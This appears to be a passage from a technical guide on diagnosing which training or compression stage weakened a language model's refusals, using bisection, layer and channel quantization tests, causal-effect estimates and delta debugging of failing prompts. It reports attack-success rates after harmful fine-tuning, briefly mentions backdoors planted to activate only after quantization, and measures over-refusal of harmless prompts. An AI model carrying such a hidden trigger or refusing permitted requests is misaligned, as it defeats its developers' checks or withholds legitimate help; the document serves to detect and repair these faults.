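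A higher refusal rate can also be misleading evidence of a repair. Ruellan tried mixing examples of refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones into later fine-tuning. In Mistral 7B, the success rate of harmful requests fell to 51.1 points below the original model's, but over-refusal on a hard set of harmless prompts rose by 53.4 points, so the model was refusing far more requests of both kinds. Training the model to match the original's output probabilities changed both rates much less, lowering harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raising over-refusal by 5.1 on average.

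### Estimating a stage's effect without rebuilding

All these tests need new systems, and for early stages that means training. The method from *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* avoids this by estimating the results of omission tests. Zhang and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, define the causal effect of a stage as

effect = score of the actual final model − score of the final model if training had skipped the stage

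The score can be any smooth measure of behaviour. For refusals, a team might use the log-probability of a standard refusal. The team can't use the refusal rate directly, because the method depends on how the score responds to tiny changes in the weights, and a count of refusals changes only in jumps.

As explained earlier, the method follows the stage's weight changes through all the later training, then multiplies what remains by the score's sensitivity to each weight. In plain gradient descent, one later step multiplies a small change by roughly

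1 − learning rate × curvature

Zhang and colleagues' full version also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and for weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

In the earlier example with one weight, later training halved the suspected stage's change from 4 to 2. If each extra unit of weight lowers the refusal score by 3, the stage's estimated effect on the score is −6. The estimate is exact in this example because later training shrinks every change by the same factor and the score changes linearly with the weight.

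To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with every 4 removed, then inserted a single 4 at one step. The method correctly estimated that this step had a large positive effect on recognizing 4s. They also tested it on mislabelled digits and on stages with rotated images. Across these experiments, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

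They also used the estimates to choose which stages to skip. A network trained to recognize blond hair in photographs can come to rely on gender, because the two are correlated in the data. The researchers divided the network's training into ten stages and estimated how much each one taught it about gender. Retraining without the top two lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113. Skipping the stage with the most negative estimated effect raised it by 0.086. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because skipping the stages had the predicted effects.

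None of the tests involved refusals or preference training. Each correlation compares estimates with results across test examples for a single stage, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the method gets the total size of a stage's effect right or ranks the stages correctly.

The main weakness is that the estimate is first-order: it treats training and the final score as straight lines around the path that training actually took. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error is at most

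(*L* / 2) × *D*² × e^(2*ηΛT*)

Here *D* is the combined size of the stage's weight changes, *η* is the highest learning rate, *Λ* measures how strongly training can amplify small differences, and *T* is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. *L* depends on how sharply the loss and the score can curve. Doubling the size of the stage's changes quadruples the limit. A team should be most doubtful about a large early stage with a high learning rate and a lot of training after it. A tipping point in refusal is another reason for doubt, because the slope may be very different on each side of it.

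Even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem of interactions. The definition describes an omission test, so in the two-by-two example the correct answers would be −19 for task fine-tuning and −20 for quantization. These add up to a loss of 39, but the real loss is 22. The method also doesn't directly cover rounding, a change of architecture or a new chat template, because it follows changes through gradient-based training.

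### Equal models that later training affects differently

An early stage can matter even when no test shows any difference right after it. Lu and colleagues showed this with the small models they built from an early version of OLMo 2 1B. They trained six copies, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, including ordinary web text, mathematics, and "safety text" made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO.

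After SFT, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often and scored similarly on instruction following and general ability. DPO then weakened their refusals by different amounts. The researchers also trained two copies on both web text and safety text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO.

| Last pretraining text | AdvBench | BeaverTails | Unsafe XSTest prompts |
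|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

Safety text protected refusals if it came last, but mostly didn't if web text followed it. The same pattern appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. The web-text and safety-text copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points with web text and 6.1 points with safety text.

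In the two-by-two test's terms, this is an interaction between pretraining text and preference training. On average, the web-text copy lost 8.2 points more than the safety-text copy during DPO, though the two had looked alike before it. Prefix tests would correctly show that refusals fell during DPO, but not that the size of the fall depended on the pretraining text.

The effect may be small in a fully trained model. The difference between the web-text and safety-text copies shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the researchers started from a version with about ten times as much earlier training, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion tokens. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless prompts, and a separate classifier's scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse more than an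 ability to recognize harm.

A team can look for such hidden differences by running the suspected stage on two earlier versions of the model that refuse equally often. If one then refuses much less often than the other, replacing the stage's data may not be the only fix.

### The order of compression

Reordering the same stages can also change the result. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares both orders on language and vision models and proposes applying the weaker compression first and the stronger one last.

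In one test, Kim and colleagues pruned 5% of a language model and quantized it to different numbers of bits. At 8 bits, the order made almost no difference to perplexity. At 4 bits, quantizing first gave a perplexity about 50 points higher than pruning first when they removed individual weights, and about 9 points higher when they removed whole blocks. This is partly because removing some of the weights in a group changes what the quantization software has to round. They call the extra error "interference".

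*A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj, 2025) applied pruning, distillation and 4-bit quantization to Qwen2.5 3B in all six orders. The six compressed models were all the same size. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 3.4.

| Order | Perplexity | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prune, distil, quantize | 5.0 | 0.73 |
| Distil, prune, quantize | 5.6 | 0.64 |
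| Prune, quantize, distil | 5.6 | 0.61 |
| Distil, quantize, prune | 53.4 | 0.15 |
| Quantize, distil, prune | 24.1 | 0.08 |
| Quantize, prune, distil | 34.5 | 0.06 |

The researchers blame early quantization, but more specifically, the three bad orders all quantize before pruning, while the three better ones prune first. The bad orders may have suffered partly from an extra conversion, because a model quantized early had to go back to higher precision for the next step and then be quantized again at the end.

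Both studies measured quality, not refusals. Refusals can collapse while quality holds steady, so an order that preserves quality may not be safe. In the invented pipeline, the company prunes before quantizing, the order both studies' results would support at 4 bits, and refusals still fell. If the company tries the other order, it should treat the result as a new system and run a full refusal test, because tests with pruning or quantization omitted would not predict how the reversed pipeline behaves.

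### Stages that train and quantize at once

Some pipelines combine training and compression, so there is no version between the two to test. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while the training algorithm updates a more precise copy, so the model learns to tolerate the rounding. Chhawri and colleagues mention a method that trains an adapter in the same way. Other methods prune and quantize in one procedure, and *Q-realign* (2026) restores a fine-tuned model's refusals during quantization.

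For bisection, the team should treat such an operation as one stage. If the search ends there, the team can still run an approximate two-by-two test by training a second model on the same data in the ordinary way, then testing both models with and without rounding. If both refuse less without rounding, the training data is the likelier cause. If rounding weakens refusals only in the ordinary model, quantization-aware training is protecting them.

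This test can show which combination to deploy, but it can't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the rounding. During quantization-aware training, the model learns to compensate for rounding errors, so the precise copy differs from the model that ordinary training would have produced. It may even behave oddly without those errors.

The stage where a failure appears may not be the one that caused it. In attacks cited by Kaya, a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized because of something planted earlier, even when training and quantization are separate.

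## Narrowing the fault within a stage and confirming it

Identifying weight quantization or domain fine-tuning as the faulty stage still leaves a lot to examine. Quantization alters every layer of the model, and a fine-tuning stage may make thousands of updates from tens of thousands of examples. Compiler developers use LLVM's debug counters to narrow a fault to individual changes within a pass, and a team can divide a model's stages in several similar ways.

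| What the team varies | Type of stage | What one test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Training | Load a checkpoint saved partway through |
| Training examples | Training | Retrain without some of the examples |
| Layers | Compression | Compress some layers and leave the others alone |
| Channels | Quantization | Change which numbers share a step size |
| Bit width | Quantization | Compress again with more or fewer bits |

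Choosing which layers to compress is the closest equivalent to using a debug counter, because a team can compress any set of layers without training. If the compression method uses calibration data, the team should compress the whole model once and then restore individual layers to their original weights, since recalibrating for each test could change the rounding in other layers.

A checkpoint saved at training step 300 lets you test the effect of the first 300 steps without extra training, but skipping only step 300 means repeating every step after it.

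### Training steps and training examples

*RefusalGuard* followed one fine-tuning run of Llama 3.1 8B through six checkpoints. The researchers first found a small set of directions in the original model's activations that are linked to refusal. At each checkpoint they measured attack success (the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer) and two signs of internal change, alignment and drift. Alignment is how closely the activations on harmful prompts still follow the original refusal directions. Drift is how far the directions themselves have turned, with 0 meaning not at all.

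| Training step | Attack success | Alignment | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 23% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 700 | 31% | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The checkpoint that a bisection returns here would depend on the threshold. If a rise of more than 5 points in attack success counts as a failure, the first failing checkpoint is step 200. With a limit of 10 points it is step 400, and with 20 points it is step 700. Attack success rose by roughly 3 to 6 points per 100 steps throughout, so none of these steps marks a distinct change. A team with a curve like this should examine the training data and method as a whole. If refusals instead dropped sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, the examples used in those steps would be the first thing to check.

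Drift and attack success rose together, but any two quantities that grow during a run will be correlated. The paper's remedy gives better evidence that the internal change matters. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to its activations, penalizing the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. The rest of each edit is unpenalized, so it can still be fitted to the task. With this penalty, attack success reached only 12% after 1,000 steps, and drift reached 0.11.

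The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty. As it grew, attack success after training fell from 41% with no penalty to 27%, 17%, 12%, 9% and then 7%, while a usefulness score fell from 0.781 to 0.749. This steady decline in attack success makes it more likely that movement along these directions caused much of the weakening in refusals. However, a penalty that only limited training might also lower attack success. A team can check for this by penalizing the same number of randomly chosen directions. Even a clear result would not identify the examples that caused the movement, and the paper is unclear about what data this run used.

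Finding those examples is harder than finding a faulty change in a compiler, because a few can be enough. In the paper's main experiment, LoRA training on just ten harmful examples left the same Llama model with an attack success rate of 70.5% on AdvBench. When harmful examples are scattered through a dataset, removing half of them may achieve very little. *Q-realign* gives figures for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca with different proportions of harmful examples mixed in:

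| Harmful examples in the data | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 5% | 40.4% |
| 10% | 44.2% |
| 20% | 51.0% |

Cutting the share of harmful examples from 10% to 5% lowered the harmful score by less than 4 points. A search that removed half of the harmful examples would produce almost no recovery and might wrongly rule out the removed examples as a cause.

Ranking the examples first, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2's preference data, avoids this problem if most of the harmful examples end up near the top. The team can then search for how many to remove, for instance by retraining without the top 1,000 and then without the top 10,000. For each retrained model, it should also train a control with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because any change to the dataset may shift the refusal rate a little.

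### Layers in a quantized cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* searches much more finely within a compression stage. For every token a model has already read, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model produces the next token, each layer compares the latest token with the stored keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, then mixes the values in those proportions. Cache quantization rounds these stored numbers.

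The study used eleven chat models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and 1,894 prompts from five sets. The main measure was the share of prompts refused with a 16-bit cache that the same model answered with a rounded cache. This measure ignores new refusals, so a loss of a few percent may only reflect the ordinary instability of labels.

Bit width is the simplest thing to vary. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and about 92% at 2 bits. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits, while Qwen2.5 7B had already lost 90.3% at 4 bits. There are so few widths that a team may as well test them all. It should also test the exact number format. On a real server, Qwen lost 7 of 99 refusals with one 8-bit format and 30 of 99 with another, although it had lost only 0.2% in a simulation of evenly spaced 8-bit rounding.

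To find the sensitive layers, the researchers rounded one layer's cache to 3 bits, kept the others at 16 bits, and repeated this for every layer, using a set of 63 prompts.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost when only that layer is rounded | Layers that each cost over 10% of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 68.8% | 8 of 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 34.2% | 12 of 32 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 31 | 23.5% | 33 of 48 |
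| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0 of 42 |

Qwen has one layer that matters far more than the rest, while Yi appears to have dozens of moderately sensitive ones. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, however, no single Yi layer accounted for more than 5.9% of refusals. The researchers take the lack of a clear peak as confirmation that refusal in Yi depends on many layers, but it also means that the count of 33 sensitive layers depends on the prompts.

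They also rounded the first layer, then the first two, and so on, which works like the limit in LLVM's bisection option. These are some of the results for Mistral:

| Layers rounded to 3 bits | Refusals lost |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 18.4% |
| 0–2 | 47.4% |
| 0–3 | 81.6% |
| 0–7 | 78.9% |
| 0–15 | 76.3% |
| 0–21 | 52.6% |
| 0–31 (all) | 60.5% |

Suppose a team counts losing more than half the refusals as a failure. A bisection would test rounding the first 16, 8, 4, 2 and 3 layers and stop at layer 3, which is also the most sensitive layer when rounded alone. But rounding more layers does not always increase the loss. With a limit of 65% instead of 50%, the fully rounded cache would pass, so the team would never start the search, even though rounding only the first four layers would fail.

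Omission tests can mislead here too. When the researchers kept layers 0 to 2 at 16 bits and rounded the rest, Mistral lost 89.5% of its refusals, compared with 60.5% when they rounded every layer. Each rate is based on only 38 refusals, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. A team that ran only this omission test might conclude that rounding the first three layers protects refusals, but Mistral lost 47.4% of its refusals when the researchers rounded only those layers.

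The results on Qwen are more consistent with each other. Rounding layer 0 alone removed 68.8% of refusals, rounding all 28 layers removed 83.3%, and rounding all except layer 0 removed 33.3%. Layer 0 is therefore the main site of the damage, but other layers contribute.

### Channels and the choice of remedy

A fault can be narrower than a layer. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and some channels have a much wider range than others. When channels share a step size, a wide one makes the rounding coarser for the narrow ones, just as one large weight does for its group. A separate step size for each channel avoids this.

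*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses this fact as a diagnostic test. At each model's most sensitive layer, the researchers compared one shared step size with a separate step size for every channel and calculated

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate steps / refusals lost with a shared step)

The reduction was 100% for Gemma and 54.5% for Qwen. A high value suggests that refusal depends on narrow channels that the shared step wiped out, while a value near zero would suggest that it depends on the wide channels, which separate steps barely help. No model scored below 50%, so the study has no clear example of refusals that depend mainly on wide channels. In eight of the nine models studied most closely, rounding only the keys caused most or all of the damage.

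Given this diagnosis, one possible remedy is to keep a few sensitive layers at 16 bits, and another is to give each group of 64 channels its own step size. The table compares both on AdvBench, along with a version that protects two layers chosen by how the model distributes its attention.

| Model and cache width | Refusals lost, no remedy | Layers 0–1 kept at 16 bits | Two layers chosen by attention | Groups of 64 channels |
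|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 2.7% |

Protecting two of Qwen's layers uses 7% more cache memory, and smaller groups use about 3% more. The chosen remedy reduced the losses in all nine models, and it recovered 52% to 98% of the loss in the eight models where the loss was substantial. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. It also pointed to the right remedy for OLMo 2 7B, which was not in the main study.

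The choice of remedy still needs testing. By the paper's rules, Mistral should need both remedies because so many of its layers are sensitive, but the researchers prescribe only groups of 64. The layer tests also used coarser rounding than a real server would, and the layer rankings under the two kinds of rounding correlated only moderately (0.42 to 0.50). Protecting more layers can also be less effective, since keeping Qwen's layers 0 to 3 at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only layers 0 and 1.

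### Why an important component may not be the faulty one

Ranking components by the harm each does alone can be a poor guide to which ones to protect. In Mistral's cache, the experiment first identified the three layers that did the most harm when rounded alone. Keeping those three at 16 bits and rounding the rest still lost 13.7% of refusals, while keeping layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits instead lost 10.4%.

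Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found a larger mismatch in LLaVA 1.6 13B, a model that answers questions about images. They wrote 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a similar harmless one. To look for the components behind refusal, they used activation patching, which copies one component's activations from the run on the harmless input into the run on the harmful one. They measured how much this changed the model's preference between words like "Sorry" and words like "Sure".

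The projector, which converts the image into a form the language model can use, had the largest effect, followed by attention components in layers 13 and 14. If these components were the weak point, pruning them should have weakened refusals more than pruning others. The researchers tested this by pruning half the weights in different sets of components. They counted only coherent refusals as genuine.

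| Components pruned | Genuine refusals | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| The 30 ranked highest by patching | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 random components, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| The 51 not ranked among the top 30 | 27.7% | 12.6% |

Pruning the 30 highest-ranked components weakened refusals no more than pruning 30 random ones. The last row is not a fair comparison because it involves many more components. The random sets may also have included some of the top 30, which would make a real difference harder to see. LLaVA refused only 39% of the harmful inputs before pruning, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Still, these results don't support using the patching scores to choose which components to protect from pruning.

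Patching tests whether the information passing through a component can change the answer, while pruning tests whether the component still works after losing some of its weights. A large effect from patching the projector is expected, because the projector carries everything the language model receives about the image, so replacing its output is much like replacing the image. Pruning may still have little effect on a component that carries vital information, because the component can tolerate a good deal of damage or other components may make up for what it loses.

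A change may also be most visible downstream of its cause. In *RefusalGuard*, drift was greatest at layer 16 (0.31, compared with 0.21 at layer 8). But activations at layer 16 depend on all the earlier layers, so an edit in one of those could have caused much of the drift. The LLVM bug was similar, because one pass left outdated results for another to read.

Kadadekar's internal measurements of quantized models also didn't separate the dangerous versions from the others, so internal measurements are best used to decide what to test first. Stronger evidence comes from applying the suspected change to one part of the model and then removing it, as the cache researchers did with Qwen.

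### Confirming a diagnosis

The team can confirm its diagnosis by reversing the suspected change and as little else as possible:

1. Describe the suspected change narrowly, and predict roughly how far refusals should recover without it.
2. Undo the change, or soften it if undoing it is impractical.
3. Rebuild all the later stages with their original settings, data and seeds.
4. Run the refusal test on prompts that played no part in the search.
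5. Make an equally large change somewhere else and run the same test.
6. Check over-refusal and the model's ability to do its job.

Suppose the student model in the invented pipeline has 32 layers, and the company suspects that rounding layers 8 to 11 to 4 bits weakened its refusals. The company builds three more versions of the deployed system, each with different layers restored to 16 bits but all with the same cache quantization and serving template. It tests them on 400 new harmful prompts.

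| Layers restored to 16 bits | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed system) | 70% | 4% | 81% |
| 8–11 | 87% | 5% | 81% |
| 20–23 | 72% | 4% | 81% |
| All | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Restoring the suspected layers, 8 to 11, recovers 17 of the 20 lost points. Restoring four other layers recovers 2, which could be chance. The company can conclude that rounding layers 8 to 11 causes most of the loss in this pipeline, though the same rounding might be harmless without the earlier task fine-tuning.

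The comparison with layers 20 to 23 matters because restoring precision anywhere reduces the total rounding error and might help a little. In a similar comparison from the Qwen cache results, protecting layers 0 and 1 cut the loss of refusals to 1.9%, while protecting layers 5 and 22 left it at 88.9%. For a training stage, the equivalent is to remove the same number of examples at random. For rounding errors, the team can shuffle them as Kaya did.

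New prompts matter because, when a team tests many layers (say, 32) on a few dozen prompts each, chance will probably make the worst-looking layer look worse than it is. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that rounding layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B removed 19.6% of refusals on the 63-prompt set but only 3.1% on AdvBench. Layer 3 was still the most sensitive layer, but a team that relied on the small set would have overestimated the benefit of protecting it.

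Sometimes a team can reduce the change but not fully undo it. If the deployed hardware can't store some layers at 16 bits, for example, the team could raise the suspected layers from 4 bits to 6 and then to 8. A recovery that grows with each step supports the diagnosis, as it did when the penalty in *RefusalGuard* grew stronger. An uneven recovery doesn't rule the diagnosis out, because the Mistral results show that less rounding can sometimes do more harm.

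The last check guards against a false recovery, in which the model refuses more of everything or stops making sense. When Elluru and colleagues pruned half the weights throughout the parts of LLaVA they were compressing, harmful compliance fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, but genuine refusals fell too, from 39.0% to 22.0%. Another 22.0% of the answers were incoherent.

It also helps to run the reverse experiment, adding only the suspected change to a version that refuses well. In the example, the company would round layers 8 to 11 and leave the rest at 16 bits. If refusals fall to about the deployed level, rounding those layers is enough to cause the failure in this model. If refusals stay high, the failure probably depends on rounding other layers too.

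### When a repair works in the wrong place

A successful repair at one stage does not show that the stage caused the fault. For example, *Q-realign* makes its repair during quantization, but the damage came from fine-tuning, an earlier stage.

The method starts with the original chat model, before fine-tuning. In each layer, a linear probe learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the developer quantizes the model to 8 bits with software that can adjust how it scales activations and clips large weights. Ordinary quantization chooses these settings to keep the model's outputs close to their original values. Q-realign does this only for harmless requests. For harmful ones, it chooses settings that make the following penalty small:

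penalty = ln(1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is the probe's score, which is positive when the activations look harmful and negative when they look harmless. The penalty falls from 3.05 at a score of −3 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. The quantized model therefore ends up with activations that mark harmful requests more clearly, which should make it more likely to refuse them.

With 5% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, Q-realign lowered the harmful score of Llama 2 7B from 40.4% to 7.9%. With 10%, the score fell from 44.2% to 8.7%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The method also lowered the harmful score of Gemma 2 9B from 67.1% to 4.0% and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 60.4% to 5.8%. Repairing a model with 7 billion parameters took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The main results do not include over-refusal, so a team should measure it before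 using the method.

The harmful scores of 40.4% and 44.2% come from models that had not yet been quantized, so fine-tuning had already weakened their refusals. A team that compared only two finished systems, one with ordinary 8-bit quantization and weak refusals and one with Q-realign and strong refusals, might wrongly blame ordinary quantization. A prefix test just before quantization would have revealed the earlier damage.

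Reversing a suspected change removes something from the pipeline, whereas Q-realign adds pressure towards refusal, which may restore refusals whatever caused the loss. A stricter system prompt or more safety training can do the same, and reinforcement learning restored some refusals in OLMo 3 after DPO had weakened them.

One way to tell the difference is to apply the repair to a model without the suspected fault. Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on data with no added harmful examples had a harmful score of only 3.1%, and Q-realign still lowered it to 0.8%. This reduction of about three quarters is close to the four fifths it achieved on the model trained with 5% harmful examples. The repair's success is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong. Q-realign may still be the quickest fix to deploy, but the same fine-tuning data could weaken the next model too.

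## Reducing the failing prompts

The hypothetical company now knows that 4-bit rounding weakened its model's refusals, but it still has hundreds of prompts to look through and little idea which kinds of request were affected. Compiler engineers with a similar problem shrink the failing program before they study it.

A short test case is easier to understand than a long one, and it often covers several bug reports that differ only in irrelevant details. In July 1999, the developers of the web browser Mozilla had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and they asked volunteers to simplify them. Software now does much of this work, and *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes reductions of 95–99% as common.

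For a model, the counterpart is a small set of prompts, or one short prompt, that the earlier version refuses and the later version answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call an item a "negative flip" when the old version gets it right and the new version gets it wrong. They studied question answering, mathematics and code, but the idea also applies to refusals. In the invented pipeline, version 5 refuses 360 of 400 prompts and version 6 refuses 280. Suppose 88 prompts went from refusal to compliance and 8 went the other way. The 88 are negative flips, so the negative flip rate is 88/360, or 24%.

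### How ddmin works

Hildebrandt and Zeller published the delta debugging algorithm ddmin in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000). The algorithm treats the input as a list of elements, such as lines or words, and needs an automatic test with three possible results: the failure occurs, it doesn't occur, or the result is unresolved.

1. Split the elements into two parts of about the same size.
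2. Test each part alone. If one still fails, discard everything else and go back to step 1.
3. If no part fails alone, test each complement, which is everything except one part. If a complement fails, discard the missing part and go back to step 2 with the remaining parts.
4. If no complement fails, split the elements into twice as many parts, or into single elements if there are too few, and go back to step 2.
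5. Stop when every part is a single element and no complement fails.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses the question "How do I blow up a wedding photo?" because it refuses any text that contains both "blow" and "up". In this example, a refusal counts as the failure. The table leaves out combinations that ddmin has already tested.

| Test | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "How do I blow"; "up a wedding photo" | answered |
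| 3–6 | "How do"; "I blow"; "up a"; "wedding photo" | answered |
| 7 | "I blow up a wedding photo" | refused, so "How do" goes |
| 8 | "I blow wedding photo" | answered |
| 9 | "I blow up a" | refused, so "wedding photo" goes |
| 10–13 | "I"; "blow"; "up"; "a" | answered |
| 14 | "blow up a" | refused, so "I" goes |
| 15 | "blow a" | answered |
| 16 | "blow up" | refused, so "a" goes |

Halving alone would fail here, as it did with cos and sin, because the first split separates the two words that matter. Testing complements avoids this problem.

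The result, "blow up", is 1-minimal because the model refuses it but doesn't refuse either word alone. In general, a failing set *S* is 1-minimal if, for every element *e* in *S*, *S* without *e* doesn't fail. A smaller failing set may still exist. For example, deleting one bracket from a program usually makes it invalid, but deleting both brackets of a pair might leave a shorter program that still fails. Finding the smallest failing set for certain could require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of *n* elements.

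ddmin takes *n*² + 3*n* tests in the worst case and at most 2 log₂ *n* in the best case, where one element causes the failure by itself. For eight words those limits are 88 and 6, and the photo question took 16 tests.

Hildebrandt and Zeller tried ddmin on a report that Mozilla crashed when a user printed a certain web page. They recorded the user's session and replayed parts of it automatically. In 82 tests, ddmin reduced the 95 user actions to 3: opening the print dialogue from the keyboard, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. In another 57 tests, it reduced the page from 896 lines of HTML to a single line containing a SELECT tag, which creates a menu. The two searches took 35 minutes. The original page had several SELECT tags, but ddmin returned only one.

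### Harmless prompts that a model refuses

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that applies ddmin to over-refusal. In one example, the tool traced a chatbot's refusal of "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill". The chatbot answered after a rewriting model replaced that word with "terminate".

DDOR first divides a prompt into sentences. When only one sentence is left, it splits that sentence into words. It tests complements (the text left after removing a part) but never small parts alone, which probably keeps the text closer to normal language. The model under test always outputs its most likely next word, which makes results more repeatable. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, labels the response. Three people labelled 400 of the responses, and their majority verdict matched the classifier's on 394.

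The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Finding a fragment took about 11 model calls per prompt on XSTest, where prompts average 8 words, and 18 calls on OR-Bench, where they average 18 words. The researchers then compared rewriting only the fragment with rewriting the whole prompt. The table shows the average share of wrongly refused prompts that the models answered after each kind of rewrite.

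| Prompts | Only the fragment rewritten | Whole prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| OR-Bench | 52.0% | 63.9% |

On OR-Bench, editing only the fragment kept prompts closer to their original meaning, but nearly half were still refused. The researchers attribute this to other triggers that remained in the longer prompts, which fits their caution that a fragment is a minimal sufficient trigger and not the unique cause of a refusal. One prompt may contain several of these fragments, and DDOR returns only one. A fragment may also trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt did. In the invented example, "blow up" no longer mentions the photo, so a model might refuse it as a request about explosives.

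Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes the same problem in code. Suppose a program fails on any HTML tag without a matching closing tag, and the input is `<A></A><B>`. `<B>` causes the failure, but ddmin may return `<A>`, because removing `</A>` while reducing the input leaves `<A>` unmatched.

Some fragments make little sense to a person, such as "creating a duplicate ethical?", which DDOR found for GPT-5. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) similarly found that older language models often kept their predictions when only one or two words of the input were left, while people did worse on the shortened inputs. A fragment is therefore a clue about what the model reacts to, and an engineer should read it next to the full prompt.

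### When the failure is a lost refusal

Lost refusals are harder to reduce because the failure is now an answer, and models answer almost any harmless text. For example, version 5 might reasonably decline a mild request like "Write an insulting poem about my classmate Sam", while version 6 writes the poem. If the test checks only whether version 6 complies, ddmin will try "Write an insulting poem", then "Write an", then "Write". Version 6 answers all three, so the search returns the word "Write" after three tests. Deleting words has turned a harmful request into a harmless one that version 6 is right to answer.

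Compiler engineers face a very similar problem when they reduce test programs. The C language leaves the behaviour of some faulty programs undefined, so two compilers can produce different results from such a program without either having a bug. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) note in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* that plain delta debugging often produces these programs. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, a post on Regehr's blog, puts the chance of getting one at "roughly 100%" if the test doesn't check for undefined behaviour. In the post's example, a reduction without the check produced a program that wrote outside the bounds of an array.

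For a lost refusal, the test therefore needs both versions of the model and a separate check on the request:

| Earlier version | Later version | Is the request still harmful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | Yes | Failure reproduced, so keep the shorter prompt |
| Refuses | Refuses | Yes | Failure gone |
| Complies | Complies | Yes or no | Failure gone |
| Refuses | Complies | No | Unresolved |
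| Either one gives an incoherent or inconsistent answer | | Yes or no | Unresolved |

Requiring a refusal from the earlier version rules out the prompt "Write", which both versions answer. The check on the request is still necessary because the earlier version may over-refuse. It might decline the single word "insulting", while the later version asks what the user means. That change in behavior is an improvement.

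The judge that detects refusals may be poor at this check. Zhou and colleagues also asked their classifier whether 300 prompts were harmful, and it wrongly flagged 77 of the 102 harmless ones. A search using that classifier could easily reduce a prompt to a harmless fragment. Their pair of larger models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged only 6 of the harmless prompts and missed 1 of the 198 harmful ones. Those tests used complete prompts rather than fragments, so a person should still read the final result of any reduction.

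A reduced prompt can also be harmful in a different way from the original. Zeller calls a similar problem the "precision effect". ddmin reduced random input for the program flex to 2,121 characters when any crash counted as the failure, but the shortest result was 6,749 characters when the crash had to happen at the same place as before. For refusals, a team can require the reduced request to stay in the same harm category as the original. The result will be longer but more likely to show the original fault.

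If a prompt surrounds a plain request with documents, formatting instructions or earlier conversation turns, the search can keep the request intact and delete only the text around it. This suits failures like the one Goodfire found in OLMo 2, where the model refused the plain requests both before and after DPO.

As in bisection, the chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of tests. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) describes a ddmin tool that shortens the worked examples in a prompt. To guard against wrong results, the tool repeats every successful test and treats the result as unresolved if the repeat gives a different one.

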